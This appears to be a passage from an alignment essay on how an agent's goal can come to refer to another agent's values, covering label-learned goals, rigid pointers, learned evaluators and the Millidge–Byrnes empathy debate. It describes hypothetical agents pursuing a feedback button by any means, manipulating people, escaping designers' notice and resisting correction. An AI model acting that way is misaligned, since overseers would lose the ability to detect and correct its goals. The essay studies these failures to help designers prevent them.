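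Since de Blanc chooses φ by how well the models predict each other, the map can also ignore distinctions that matter to the designers. For example, A's old model might recognise paperclips by shape, while its new one also represents whether the metal is still springy. If springy and limp clips behaved alike in everything the old model could predict, a map from new states to old ones might well treat both as paperclips. A could then satisfy its utility function by making clips that can't hold paper. Whether that was the goal all along depends on what "paperclip" meant, and the old model could not represent the difference.

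Some concepts may survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and whose models each have latent variables that fully explain how the two sets are related. They prove that the first agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's latent variables exactly when its variable accounts for everything the two sets have in common and can be worked out from either set alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Separate portions of the gas share a temperature, so measuring any one portion is enough to find it, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict those of another.

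This helps de Blanc's agent with the thermostat somewhat, because a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the gas should still determine the gas's temperature, however it represents atoms. The theorem also tolerates small errors in its conditions. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such variables don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show that the things designers care about are among them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that the work on natural latents still has big gaps and too few precisely worked examples.

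The test for adoption has the same problem, because it assumes that A describes complete outcomes in the same way before and after it models B. After an ontological crisis, the old and new rankings cover different sets of outcomes. Comparing them requires a map between the two sets, and whether A's goal counts as changed can depend on which map is used. In the corridor example, the agent has no reason to move toward anyone else's values in particular. But its stored function is the same, symbol for symbol, under every translation, so inspecting the file would not reveal where the agent will now walk.

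## How a goal can come to refer to the modelled agent's values

The corridor agent's goal moved because its map of the corridor changed, not because of anyone else's preferences. When an agent models another agent, B, its world model also contains variables for what B likes, approves of and intends. If the designers only loosely specified what the agent's goal refers to in the world, the goal may come to refer to one of these variables. This can happen when B supplied the examples that define the goal, when the goal referred to B from the start, or when the agent can affect the content of its goal.

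### Learning a goal from B's labels

Suppose A's designers can't write down what a paperclip is, so they ask B to label 1,000 objects from the workshop, each "good" if it is a paperclip and "bad" if it isn't. A's goal is to make as many good objects as possible, where "good" means whatever property the labels track.

Among 990 of the objects, B approves of the clips and nothing else. The other ten are six rusty clips, which B labels "bad" because they would stain an album, and four pairs of stamp tweezers, which B can't resist labelling "good". All ten labels match B's approval, not whether the object is a clip.

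At first, A's world model has no variable for B's approval. The best explanation it can find is that the labels track clips and that B makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time. We can measure how well this fits by its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the labels B actually chose:

10 ln 0.01 + 990 ln 0.99 ≈ −46 − 10 = −56

Later A learns to model B, and "B approves of it" becomes available as an explanation. This fits every label. If we still allow it an error rate of 0.1 per cent, its log-likelihood is

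1,000 ln 0.999 ≈ −1

The approval explanation is ahead by about 55 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A should also penalise complicated explanations, and B's tastes are presumably more complicated than bent wire. Suppose the approval explanation takes 20 more bits to state, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. Its prior odds are then about a million to one against. But 20 bits is only about 14 nats, so approval is still ahead by about 41 nats, or odds of about 7 × 10¹⁷ to one.

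The result doesn't depend much on the error rates. If both explanations have an error rate of 1 per cent, each disputed object adds ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence for the approval explanation. Four such objects would be enough to overcome the penalty.

A concludes that "good" means "approved by B". None of the 1,000 objects was a stamp, but A knows that B approves of stamps, so it starts printing them. The utility function stored in A's file is still to make as many good objects as possible.

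A could not have interpreted the labels this way until it could model B. Before then, the ten exceptions looked like accidental labelling errors, and A made paperclips. The designers might have tested A throughout this time and found nothing wrong. A's interpretation changed because its world model improved, which the designers would normally welcome.

However, the shift matters only because A's goal is "whatever the labels track". If U counted clips, A would become just as confident that B labels by approval, but it would treat this as a fact about B and keep making clips. The same would be true if the designers had used the labels to build a clip detector and then fixed U to that detector before A met B.

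A's goal may even come to refer to a button press instead of B's approval. Suppose B gives each label by pressing a green or a red button. "B presses the green button" fits all 1,000 labels as well as "B approves" does, and it may be simpler because it requires modelling less of B's psychology. If A learned this goal, it would have a reason to get the green button pressed by any means available. Demski sees this as an example of a general failure, in which a learner too literally equates the process that produces the feedback with what the feedback was meant to teach. The feedback can't discourage this, since an accurate model of the feedback process predicts the feedback extremely well.

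Demski suggests that designers could also give feedback on how the system thinks, to favour the intended reading even though it fits the data slightly worse. In the example, this feedback would have to favour the intended reading by more than 41 nats. That margin would have to grow as labels were added, because another 1,000 labels with ten more exceptions would add another 55 nats in favour of approval.

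### Copying B's values or pointing to them

Agent C has wanted "whatever B wants" from the start, so its goal refers to B's values without having to change. But its designers could have stored this goal in several ways, and C's later behaviour depends on which one they chose.

The philosopher Saul Kripke called an expression rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Richard Nixon" is rigid, but "the US president in 1970" is not, because it would have referred to Hubert Humphrey if he had won the 1968 election. A goal can refer to B's values in either way.

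Suppose that on Monday B wants stamps. The designers could store the word "stamps", the dated description "what B wants on Monday", or the undated description "what B wants". With the undated description, C might judge a future by what B wants when C chooses, or by what B will want when the outcome arrives. This resembles the difference between realistic and hedonistic agents, except that the wants are B's.

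| What happens | "Stamps" | "What B wants on Monday" | "What B wants as C chooses" | "What B wants as the outcome arrives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B comes to prefer coins on Tuesday | C supplies stamps | C supplies stamps | C supplies coins from Tuesday | C supplies coins |
| C learns that B wanted coins all along | C supplies stamps | C supplies coins | C supplies coins | C supplies coins |
| C could persuade B to want gravel | no gain | no gain | no gain | C gains if gravel is easier to supply |

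The second row shows how a rigid description differs from a copy. What B wanted on Monday doesn't change, but C can be wrong about it and correct itself later. If C instead stores only a copy, the word "stamps", it also stores any mistake it made about what B wanted.

Demski discusses versions of the two middle columns. If C always serves B's current values, it gains nothing by making B easier to please. It might still manipulate B when those values favour doing so, for example to keep B fond of stamps. C's goal also changes whenever B's does, so C may undo its earlier work. Demski thinks this may be the best anyone can do for a person whose own values conflict over time, but a powerful assistant's inconsistency might do much more damage than the person could alone.

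Alternatively, C could serve the person as they were when they switched it on. Its goal would then be more stable, but it might manipulate their later self or stop them from switching it off. Demski notes that a correctly working C would do either only when the earlier self would have endorsed it, but this may not reassure someone who has since changed their mind.

Lewis faced a similar choice in ethics. In 1989 he proposed that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. This seems to imply that horrible things could have been good if our dispositions had been different. One response is to make the description rigid, so that values are whatever we are *actually* disposed to value. Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. Similarly, designers who tie C's goal to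 what B wanted on Monday prevent anyone from changing the goal by changing B, but what B wanted on Monday may have been bad.

The two versions of the adoption test treat copying and pointing differently. As long as C's goal is "what B wants", learning about B changes C's ranking of outcomes only if the descriptions of those outcomes leave out what B wants. An engineer might replace this goal with "stamps", which is what C's model of B currently predicts B wants, so that C doesn't have to consult the model.

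If outcomes include B's wants, C's ranking changes. The value of an outcome in which B wants coins but gets stamps rises from 0 to 1, and the value of one in which B wants coins and gets them falls from 1 to 0. C now values stamps for their own sake, as B does on Monday, and its model of B is the reason, so C has adopted B's value. If outcomes leave out B's wants, C's values barely change. Stamps go from 0.95 to 1 and coins from 0.05 to 0. So this version of the test, which showed a change when C was only learning about B, shows almost none when C adopts B's value.

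### When an agent can affect what its goal says

An agent may also be unsure what its utility function is, like the one in Armstrong's example of cakes and deaths. *value learners and wireheading* describes a similar rule, proposed by Dewey in 2011, that weights each candidate utility function by its probability given a history of actions and observations. The agent's actions help determine that history, so they can affect which candidate gets the most weight.

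In Demski's extreme case, the agent can do this without asking anyone a leading question. Its designers define its goal as whatever an idealised version of human society would decide after long reflection. This society exists only as a description in the agent's utility function, and the agent has to work out what the society would decide. While doing so, the agent discovers that the society contains an exact copy of itself.

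Suppose A is this agent. Left alone, the society is equally likely to choose clips or stamps, and A can make either 100 clips or 300 stamps. A therefore expects a utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200. But suppose the society would choose stamps if its AI recommended them. The copy runs the same program as A, so it will recommend whatever A would recommend in its place. If A adopts the policy of recommending stamps, it can expect a utility of 300.

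A has in effect chosen its own goal, without editing its file or deceiving anyone who exists. Whether A would do this depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, A has nothing to gain, because its choice can't cause anything in an imaginary society. An agent does gain if it regards its copy's choice as depending on the same decision as its own. Such an agent would also tend to do well in Newcomb's problem, so the same decision theory that helps it there may cause trouble here.

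Demski suggests that the same thing could happen without an exact copy, if the idealised people thought about the agent in enough detail for its decisions to influence them. For example, A's goal might be whatever B would want after thinking carefully about A. B would then consider what A is disposed to do, so A could influence B's conclusion by being disposed to act differently.

Putting a date on the goal doesn't help, because the society's decision doesn't happen at any particular time. Demski mentions adding a mechanism that keeps the agent out of the society. The best proposal he has seen, which he thinks comes from Armstrong, is to remove the manipulative pathways from the agent's model before it chooses. In the example, A would calculate as if nobody listened to the copy, and both policies would be worth 200. But Demski doesn't know how to tell which pathways are manipulative. A society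 that never heard from an AI might also make worse decisions about what AIs should do.

### Why goal-content integrity may not catch the shift

A realistic agent would refuse to replace its utility function with B's, but it would let B's labels have much the same effect, because goal-content integrity applies only when A considers a change to U. A never considers one when it learns from the labels. It updates P, as it does whenever it learns something, and the meaning of "good" changes as a result.

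A also can't detect the shift afterwards by checking whether its plan serves its goal. Suppose A can make 100 rusty clips or 80 stamps. Before the shift, it scores these options at 100 and 0, so it makes the clips. After the shift, it scores them at 0 and 80, so it makes the stamps. Each plan passes the check when A chooses it, because the check relies on the variable that changed.

A's goal is whatever the labels track, and "is a clip" was only its best guess about what that is. By this standard, modelling B lets A correct a mistake, so A has reason to welcome the shift even if it foresees it. If its goal were to make clips, it might instead refuse to study B. Goal-content integrity could then make things worse, because A would have a reason to resist if the designers noticed the stamps and tried to make it count clips instead.

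The designers might not notice the change. In an informal classification of ontological crises, Armstrong suggests that the most dangerous outcome is a utility function that resembles the old one but with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. He thinks we might have a better chance of noticing a completely scrambled utility function, because the result would be so bizarre. One commenter replied that even an agent with scrambled goals would see the advantage of keeping human onlookers happy. A's change would also be hard to detect, because its new standard agrees with the old one on 99 per cent of the objects on the bench. If B also inspects A's work, B will be pleased with the remaining 1 per cent, because A now judges the objects by B's values.

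### Re-scoring old cases

To detect the shift, the designers can save a copy of whatever A uses to decide which objects are good, before A can model B. They can later score the original 1,000 objects with both the saved copy and the current version. The two will disagree about the six rusty clips and the four pairs of tweezers, and anyone who knows B could probably guess from this that A's goal now refers to B's values.

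But the designers would have to check a few hundred of the objects to be confident of finding any of these. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of about 260 would reduce that to 5 per cent. Testing A on objects that separate the two readings, such as an ugly clip and a beautiful stamp, would be more efficient, but the designers would think of these only if they already suspected that B's approval was involved. They also couldn't detect a shift from "B approves" to "B presses the green button" by testing A on objects B has already labelled, because the two agree on all of them.

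The frozen copy also needs the old world model, because its inputs are states of that model. If A now describes the world differently, someone has to translate the new states into old ones, perhaps with a map like de Blanc's. A poor translation could hide a real shift or show one that didn't happen.

The designers also can't tell from a disagreement which version is right. If they wanted clips for holding stamp albums together, A may have been right to reject the rusty ones. And if C's goal is "what B wants", its scores should change when B's tastes do. The designers should instead check whether C scores an outcome the same as before when they hold fixed what B wants in it.

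A has no reason of its own to defer to the frozen copy, because the copy is wrong about ten objects when judged by A's present goal. So the designers must make the comparison themselves or use a mechanism that A doesn't control.

### Tying the goal to one ontology

Preventing the shift would be better. Another point in the reply to Armstrong's classification was that if the designers specify an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either explain new observations in the old terms or become increasingly confused, but its utility function will still apply in both cases.

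For A, this would mean including a variable for clips in the ontology and having U count them. The labels would then be evidence about the world, not part of the definition of "good". If the ontology were rich enough to describe B, A could learn that B labels by approval; otherwise, A would still treat the ten exceptions as noise.

This assumes that the designers can write down a prior and a utility function in the same terms, which the commenter thought quite unlikely in practice. It also assumes that the variable "clip" keeps referring to clips. A doesn't observe the variable directly, but infers its value from how the prior connects it to observations. If the prior specifies only that B's labels report clips with few mistakes, the best explanation of the labels is that "clip" applies to whatever B approves of. The shift would then happen even though the ontology had not changed. To prevent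 this, the prior also has to describe what clips are like, for instance how they bend and grip paper. The commenter similarly warned that the utility function may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposes a more flexible arrangement in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. The agent has one permanent, coarse model of the world, and its reward function applies to the states of that model. Each of its hypotheses about how the world really works may be far more detailed, but comes with an interpretation map that assigns every detailed state to a coarse one. If ι (iota) is the map and *r* the coarse reward function, the reward for a detailed state *t* is

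r(ι(t))

For example, the coarse model might represent only the number of clips. A detailed hypothesis might also include the facts that a clip is rusty and that B dislikes it, but its map would still count the object as a clip. As A learns about B, it changes the weights it gives the hypotheses, while *r* stays the same. Every hypothesis has its map from the beginning, whereas de Blanc's agent looks for a map after its ontology has changed.

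The coarse model has to be compatible with many different hypotheses, so Kosoy lets it give a range of probabilities for what happens next. But it may then also be compatible with a hypothesis whose map counts everything B approves of as a clip. Kosoy requires each map to respect the way the coarse model changes over time, which could help. Suppose that in the coarse model a clip remains a clip until someone bends it. Under the bad map, a pair of tweezers that B approves of would stop being a "clip" as soon as B stopped approving of it, even if nobody had bent it, so the map would break this rule.

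This safeguard therefore assumes that the designers know enough about clips to write rules that exclude the wrong maps. Two hypotheses with different maps might also predict the same observations, and Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning in that case. Her article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* says that when an agent can't observe its reward, the problem is learnable only under certain assumptions about the reward function.

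### Using the person's own prior

Demski argues that an AI helping someone should use that person's prior as well as their utility function. Suppose the AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust this belief. The AI might then make plans the person wouldn't trust, even if it had their utility function exactly right. If the person would trust the AI's more accurate model, an AI that started from their prior would come to trust it too, so using their prior would lose nothing.

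Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not one that the AI extracts from how they happen to behave. Without this distinction, the proposal might seem alarming, since people believe many false things.

In the labels case, the designers' prior is the one that matters. The 55 nats favoured one explanation of B's labels over another, but A used them to choose between goals. In two fuller hypotheses, B labels by approval, but the designers want clips in one and what B approves of in the other. Both hypotheses give the labels a log-likelihood of about −1, so only the prior can distinguish between them. The designers' prior strongly favours clips, because they know why they built A and may know about B's weakness for stamp tweezers.

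Demski also suggests a way to decide when a person should accept an AI's judgement about something they care about. Someone might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to recognise depression better than they could, and they could trust an AI in the same way if they believed its estimates tracked the truth. The AI shouldn't simply try to agree with the person's estimates, because it could do that by fooling them. If the designers learned that A counted tweezers as good, they would conclude that its estimates didn't track what they cared about.

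This safeguard assumes that A can find out what the designers believe and want. Armstrong has shown that observing behaviour isn't enough, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations. A could easily infer exactly the wrong values, for example by concluding that someone wants the opposite of what they appear to want and consistently fails to get it. A would need further assumptions about how people think. People seem to have such assumptions, since they often interpret each other correctly, but nobody has written them all down.

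Kosoy argues that A could be useful even if it shares the designers' prior and they already act almost optimally by it, because A can have different ways of observing and acting, including access to a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses. A's goal would still refer to the designers' values, so they would have to decide whether A should follow what they want now or what they want later.

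### Concepts that different models share

The last safeguard would define the goal with a concept that any good model of the world can recover. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are meant to be such concepts. A natural latent accounts for everything two sets of observations share and can be worked out from either set alone.

The second condition is necessary because the guarantee has to cover every latent variable the other agent might use. The other agent could, for example, use the first set of observations as its latent variable. A translation would then exist only if the first set were enough to determine the variable being translated. The same argument applies to the second set.

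One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a loaded die. The first 500 rolls give almost the same estimate of its bias as the next 500, and once the bias is known, neither batch helps to predict the other. The general properties of clips might be a natural latent for similar reasons, since A should learn much the same about them from one large boxful as from another.

But B's taste might also be a natural latent. B's approvals in the morning and in the afternoon could both reveal the same taste. Both concepts could then survive a change of world model, and A would still have to decide which one "good" refers to. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

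The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions about the relevant observations. Before A could model B, A expected occasional random exceptions among the labels, but afterwards it could predict them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a goal defined by the labels. It could cover a goal defined by the behaviour of wire, if studying B left A's predictions about wire unchanged.

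Two agents' predictions can be close by the usual measure while their natural latents are very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is also only about 50 bits. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, and the second agent's contains nothing.

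Fifty bits is a small amount, since ten objects on a bench gave 79 bits (55 nats) in favour of approval in the labels example. The post offers a partial remedy, which is to construct latents in a way that keeps them fairly similar when the predictions are similar, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. Some readers questioned whether concepts should resist such updates at all, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change the categories a scientist uses.

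In a looser kind of natural latent, either set of observations gives as much information about the variable as both sets together, but neither has to determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent approximately of this kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, so the question is unresolved.

Most of the worked examples are fairly concrete. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises Wentworth and Lorell for often discussing gases, dogs and trees but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people want an AI to care about. One reader worries that even "chair" is not a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

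"Paperclip" may be similar. Paperclips can be wire, plastic or brass, but people can use all of them to hold papers together. If that use is what makes something a paperclip, A needs some model of what people want in order to recognise one, and its designers can't make its goal entirely independent of the values A represents.

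## When the part that evaluates outcomes is learned

So far, A's designers have been able to write U down, or at least to describe what A should pursue. Often they can do neither. They may recognise a good result when they see one, or have a sensor that responds to it, but have no formula that scores every situation A might imagine. They can instead let A learn the scores from experience, which gives it a learned evaluator, a trained component that estimates how good a represented situation is. Premise 2, that learning changes only P, is false of this agent, so what A learns about B might also affect A's evaluations.

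### Desires that follow a reward

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, describes a design of this kind in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its world and uses it to plan for reward. Byrnes's agent has a world model, a fixed reward function, and a value function. The value function is the learned evaluator, and it estimates how much reward to expect from a situation onwards. An engineer could locate each of the three separately in the computer's memory, so on paper they look as well separated as the parts of A's original design.

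But the reward function can't serve as U, because the agent can't use it to evaluate imagined situations. The agent has to stub a toe to learn the reward for doing so. When it plans, it has to rely on the value function, whose inputs are the world model's representations.

Byrnes pictures the system as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent's desire for something is set at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world or the desires, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived.

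Suppose A gets a reward whenever it drops a paperclip into a tray, and B usually smiles when this happens. The demon may raise the desirability of both clips in the tray and B's smile. A would then want B to smile, although the designers never meant to reward that. If clips later bring the reward even without smiles, and smiles without clips bring no reward, the errors will gradually move the credit to the clips. If clips and smiles always come together, there will be no errors, and A will keep wanting B to smile.

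Byrnes calls part of this "finders keepers". Once a desire predicts the reward accurately, no prediction error is left to correct, so a concept the agent acquires later gets no credit even if it predicts the reward equally well. For example, a child who has learned to want candy doesn't start wanting certain brain signals after hearing that candy causes them.

The value function also makes terminal and instrumental goals harder to tell apart. It scores a situation by the reward that has tended to follow, so if B's good mood has usually led to A getting wire, A's value function will score that mood highly without working through the reasons. If B stops supplying wire, the score stays high until experience lowers it. Until then, A treats B's mood much as it would if it cared about B.

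An agent like this may resist further corrections. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the demon by default once it understands its situation, because new edits threaten its current desires. People are more selective about which changes they resist. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Researchers have found that some language models act in ways that protect dispositions they acquired in training. So a fondness for B's smiles might survive because A protected it before the errors removed it.

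One of Byrnes's variations restores some of the separation. The demon trains dozens of separate assessments of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to food, and a short, readable formula combines them into one score. In A's case, the designers could find the formula's weight on "B will be pleased" and set it to zero. They would still have to trust that the assessment labelled "there will be more clips" was really about clips.

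### LeCun's immutable cost

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes a design with a stronger fixed component. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to minimise its "energy", a measure of discomfort. The energy of a state *s* is the sum of two terms:

energy(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers hard-wire and training can't change. It covers things like pain, hunger and dangerous heat. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. It learns by retrieving past states and their subsequent costs from memory. To choose an action, an "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest energy.

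Unlike the reward function in Byrnes's design, the intrinsic cost can score predicted states as well as the present one. In this respect it is much closer to U. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

However, the intrinsic cost receives its states from a perception module and a world model, both of which learn. Its formula can stay the same while learning changes what those states represent, as happened to the agent in the corridor.

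The critic's estimate can also outweigh the intrinsic cost. Suppose A can foresee only the next few steps. One plan has an intrinsic cost of 2 over those steps, and the critic estimates a later cost of 10. Another plan has an intrinsic cost of 4, and the critic estimates a later cost of 7 because the plan ends with B smiling, which has been a good sign in A's memory. A chooses the second plan because its estimated total is 11 instead of 12. If its later cost is really 12, the total is 16, and A has chosen it because of a mistake about B, even though the immutable module calculated the intrinsic cost correctly.

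The part that evaluates outcomes could also distort the agent's perception. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in one module would affect the energy. He intends these calculations for both learning and planning. A designer who used them carelessly to train perception might get an agent that lowers its energy by seeing an empty tray as full.

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include empathy, with low energy when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans and high energy when it perceives their pain. Byrnes doubts this would work. LeCun gives few details, so in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guesses at how someone might build it. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain, praising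 the robot and so on. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

The frozen network could never drift, but it might still give the highest score to a scene in which the robot had strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin until they thanked it. The network would have to judge scenes unlike any that the raters saw, and the critic would have to estimate the costs of plans unlike any in its memory. Because the actor searches for plans with low energy, its search also favors plans that these two components wrongly score as good. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain odd textures make them irresistible.

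### Millidge's argument for empathy

In LeCun's proposal, the designers have to build in empathy. Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a learned evaluator will tend to produce empathy even if designers don't build it in. He calls the argument "pretty speculative", though he draws on a good deal of neuroscience.

A reward signal is simple, perhaps a single number, while a world model describes each situation with a huge number of variables. No agent can experience the reward for every situation, so its evaluator must generalise from those it has experienced to others with similar descriptions. A good world model also reuses concepts, so it represents being in pain, or reaching for a cup, in much the same way whoever is involved. Agent A's internal descriptions of "A is in pain" and "B is in pain" will therefore be similar. If the evaluator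 generalises smoothly, it will give them similar scores, and A will treat B's pain as bad even though only A's pain ever affected its reward.

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection had to add sympathy to a mirroring system that people used for prediction. Millidge instead thinks selection more often reduced existing empathy, for instance towards rivals. He considers mirror neurons no more surprising than neurons that respond to an object wherever it appears.

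He thinks that to avoid empathy completely, a world model would need two versions of every concept, one for the agent itself and one for everybody else. This would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

Millidge exempts AIXI and other agents that can apply their utility function to any state they imagine. Such an agent could simulate B perfectly and feel nothing about B's distress. So he accepts that a separate utility function protects an agent's goals, but argues that an agent that has to learn its evaluations doesn't have one.

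The theory predicts that empathy comes in degrees and is stronger between similar creatures. People do empathise more with their own group, and more with animals that are more closely related to humans. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat get electric shocks, and rats have refused to pull a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat. In a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents, both groups at first responded to the suffering of either side, then suppressed their response to the other side's. Millidge takes this to mean that the empathy is automatic and the suppression is learned.

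These findings fit his theory, but they would also fit an evolved mechanism for helping relatives and allies. To distinguish them, we would need to know what a learned evaluator does without such a mechanism.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes thinks it would do very little. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he compares tofu with feta, two similar-looking foods that you can pick up with a fork. Adults form separate opinions of them because the two taste different and the brain learns from the difference. By Millidge's reasoning, someone who likes tofu should like feta too.

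The same should be true of "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu". They share a concept, but only the first fills my stomach. A world model that couldn't distinguish them would make terrible predictions. An evaluator that scored them alike would keep predicting a reward that didn't come when Ahmed ate, until the learning algorithm corrected it.

Byrnes concedes that there may be some spillover before the correction happens. A child who likes tofu may have good feelings about feta until the first bite, and a baby who likes hugs may, for a while, like seeing other people get them. But he doesn't expect this to last unless some specific mechanism prevents the correction, and he wants to know what that mechanism would be. He agrees that the overlap in *meaning* lasts, since thinking about Ahmed's happiness and feeling happy yourself probably involve some of the same neurons throughout life, but he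 denies that this makes Ahmed's happiness motivating.

One reader objected that if imagining picking up tofu with a fork feels good, the feeling might well transfer to feta. Byrnes replied that this depends on why it feels good. If you enjoy the way the fork slides in, you have reason to expect the same of feta, but not if you are only hungry for tofu. Similarly, a sociopath might think of being punched when Ahmed is punched, but the sociopath dislikes being punched because it hurts, and the punch to Ahmed doesn't hurt the sociopath.

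### How quickly would the errors remove it?

A small example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose A gets a reward of 1 when it receives wire and 0 when B does. A's evaluator has a weight for each of three features, "someone gets wire", "it is A" and "it is B", and scores a situation by adding the weights of the features present. All the weights start at zero. After each event, the evaluator adjusts the weights of the features present by equal amounts to reduce its error.

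| Experience so far | "Someone gets wire" | "It is A" | "It is B" | Score if A gets wire | Score if B gets wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has received wire | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both have, many times | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |

At first, half the value spills over to B, as Millidge predicts. Once A has often seen B get wire, the spillover disappears, as Byrnes predicts. A still uses one shared concept for both events and still gives it a positive weight. Millidge is right that a complete second set of concepts would be wasteful, but A doesn't need one. It needs only enough information about who got the wire to offset the shared concept's weight.

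The spillover may survive for agents other than B. If a stranger, D, gets wire, only the shared feature is present, so A scores the event at 1/3. This spillover would disappear too if A's world model had a general feature for "someone other than A" instead of one for B in particular. If the evaluator had no features for identity at all, it would settle on a score of about 1/2 whether A or B got wire, provided the two events were equally common. That spillover would be permanent, but A would be wrong about its reward every time.

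The dispute is over whether the evaluator still scores another agent's states like the agent's own after it has had the chance to learn the difference. This depends on whether the agent meets cases in which the two bring different rewards, and whether its evaluator can tell them apart. A direct test would be to train an agent only on rewards for its own states, let it watch another agent in the same states, and track how its evaluator scores the other agent's states. If Byrnes is right, those scores should fall towards zero as training continues. Millidge suggests that larger models might have more empathy, but might also make finer distinctions.

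Byrnes's argument seems stronger for familiar situations, but Millidge's is more plausible for rare ones, where there have been few errors to learn from. That might matter for a powerful system that does things nobody has done before, but it would be risky to rely on kindness that tends to disappear with experience.

The errors may also fail to appear because B's welfare does predict A's reward. One reader of Byrnes's post imagined a very social species whose young can't survive alone, so that whatever is good for the others is usually good for them. Byrnes doubts that this would produce lasting concern. Throughout his childhood it was illegal and dangerous for him to drive, yet he started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He sees no reason why concern for one's parents should outlast dependence on them when so many other childhood habits don't last. An agent that could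 protect its evaluator from change might keep its concern after the dependence ended.

### Concern for B, or B's values?

Even if the spillover lasts, it doesn't obviously give A any of B's values. In the example, A comes to like B getting wire, but B wants stamps and already owns a mill with all the wire it could use. A has extended its own taste to B's situation.

The result is better for B if the shared concept is more abstract. Suppose A's world model represents "someone gets what they want", and A has usually been rewarded when it got what it wanted. If A comes to value that concept when it applies to B too, A will want B to be satisfied, and will use its model of B to work out that this requires stamps. Because A is concerned for B, it will switch to coins if B does.

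For A to adopt B's value, the credit would have to move again, from B's satisfaction to the stamps that usually precede it. A might then keep collecting stamps after B's death. But if the errors removed the value of B's satisfaction, they would probably remove the value of the stamps too, since A's own rewards never supported it. So adopting B's value this way requires two mistakes to go uncorrected, while concern for B requires only one.

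Concern for B's states can also conflict with B's values. A detector of joy would score the state of the people on heroin drips highly, but few of them would have chosen it. An agent that disliked B's distress might hide bad news from B, even if B would rather know.

A can also model B's feelings vividly without feeling the same way. Another of Byrnes's readers describes losing slowly at a strategy game, suddenly turning it around, and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. The reader models the dismay accurately and enjoys it, so the evaluator's response to a simulated feeling can have the opposite sign from the feeling itself.

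### Frog and Toad

Some experimental evidence bears on whether networks form shared representations of self and other. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small neural networks to play a game with two characters, Frog and Toad. Hopping over rough ground uses energy, and a character with none left can't move. The game world scrolls forward only if both characters keep moving, so each has a reason to rescue the other. A character can give up 1 unit of energy to provide its partner with 2.

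Wyrick generated about six million game states from random play and wrote a function that labelled each state with approximately the best action for Frog. The networks learned to predict the labels. They had one to three hidden layers, mostly of 5 to 50 neurons each. Wyrick tried 50 configurations and saved more than 3,500 snapshots during training.

To measure mirroring, Wyrick recorded how much each neuron's average activation rose above its normal level when only Frog was in distress, and when only Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two increases:

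score = min(increase for Frog, increase for Toad)

A neuron therefore scores well only if it responds to both. The network's index is the average score of all its neurons. Some snapshots had an index above 0.011, and others were below 0.0005.

Wyrick examined in detail one network, which chose the labelled action in 92 per cent of test states. Four of the 17 neurons in its first layer responded to distress in either character. One of these four had an average activation of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, 0.04 when Toad was, and 0.13 when both were.

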